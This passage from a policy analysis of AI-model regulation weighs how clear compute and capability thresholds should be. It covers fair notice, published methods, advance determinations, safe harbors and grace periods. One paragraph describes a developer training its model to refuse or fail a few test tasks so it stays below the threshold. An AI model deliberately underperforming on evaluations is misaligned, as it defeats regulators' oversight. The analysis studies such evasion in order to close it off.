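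### What it costs to make the rule clear

Unclear rules also hurt regulators. Mintz (2016) writes in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity* that courts have rejected too many of the EPA's rules for lack of fair notice, and that ambiguity can prevent enforcement or weaken the agency's position in settlement talks. An AI commission with a small staff could not have withstood many lost cases against companies with large legal departments.

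The simplest fix is for the regulator to publish its method of measurement. For compute, it could define in a few pages which phases count, how to treat repeated calculations and synthetic data, and what to do with merged models. For capability, it would have to specify the exam version, the tools, the number of attempts and whose result counts. A published method is rigid, however. If a developer invents a way of training that it doesn't cover, the commission has to amend the regulation, which takes at least 87 days, and the developer may benefit from the gap in the meantime.

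Advance determinations are more flexible. Oldham required the commission to provide a process for requesting one, but set no deadline for the answer and did not protect a company from penalties while it waited. A better rule might have given the commission 30 days to reply and suspended penalties until it did, provided the company had disclosed the relevant facts. But companies would have had to reveal training plans they normally keep secret, and some would have asked about imaginary models to find out where the limits were.

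California law would also have barred the commission from enforcing its answer to Birch as a general policy against everyone else until it had adopted a regulation. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's Supreme Court held that a labor agency's written enforcement policy was void because the agency had applied it generally without following the California APA. The court said that advice to one party in a specific case needs no rulemaking, so the commission could still have told Birch that its synthetic data counted.

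A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions. The measure required safe harbors for reducing harm, but none for deciding whether a company was covered. Its rule for capability expansions came closer to providing one. A company did not need to give notice if it reasonably decided, and recorded in writing, that a change did not materially increase risk, and a mistaken decision was a violation only if made in bad faith. Oldham could have extended this rule to the threshold. SB 1047's cost test was similar in that it used the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to the California Assembly's analysis.

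Excusing honest underestimates would raise the threshold in practice. If a regulator excused errors of up to 30 percent, a model with a true total of about 1.4 × 10^26 could escape penalties under a threshold of 10^26. The regulator could compensate by setting the nominal threshold at 7 × 10^25, but that would also cover some models whose true totals are below 10^26.

The 60-day grace period for registration began when a company met the definition, so it could run out before the company knew it had to register. Starting the period when the company knew, or should have known, that it met the definition would be fairer, but careless companies could dispute when they should have known. Starting it only at actual knowledge would be worse, because a developer could avoid the law by never testing its models.

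### Precise tests and broad ones

All these fixes make the threshold more precise, which also makes it easier for companies to avoid. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn of the law firm Cravath argue that the criteria must be clear, because a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They also warn that developers may train only up to a compute threshold, leaving their models more prone to error than if they had trained them further. If a capability test is published, a company could stay below the threshold by training its model to refuse or fail a few of the 200 tasks, so that it completes only 99.

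A broader definition would be harder to game. The commission might have added "or any system of comparable capability", which would cover the model that was deliberately made to score 99. But companies would have had to guess what "comparable" meant, and two evaluators could easily have disagreed. An intent requirement reduces this problem. The measure let the commission disregard transactions "designed primarily to evade" it, and a company that deliberately lowered its model's score could hardly claim surprise at a similar rule for tests. But proving intent would take internal documents or a witness.

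The regulator could also use both the precise test and the broad one. Companies would have to check their own models only against the published numbers, and would face penalties for ignoring them. The commission could designate other models under the broad standard, as the EU can for models below its compute threshold. Duties for those models would begin only after the commission had notified the developer. This would remove most of the fair-notice problem, because nobody would be penalized for failing to predict the commission's judgment. But a dangerous model that the numbers missed would be free of those duties until the commission had found it, tested it and written a decision that could survive in court.
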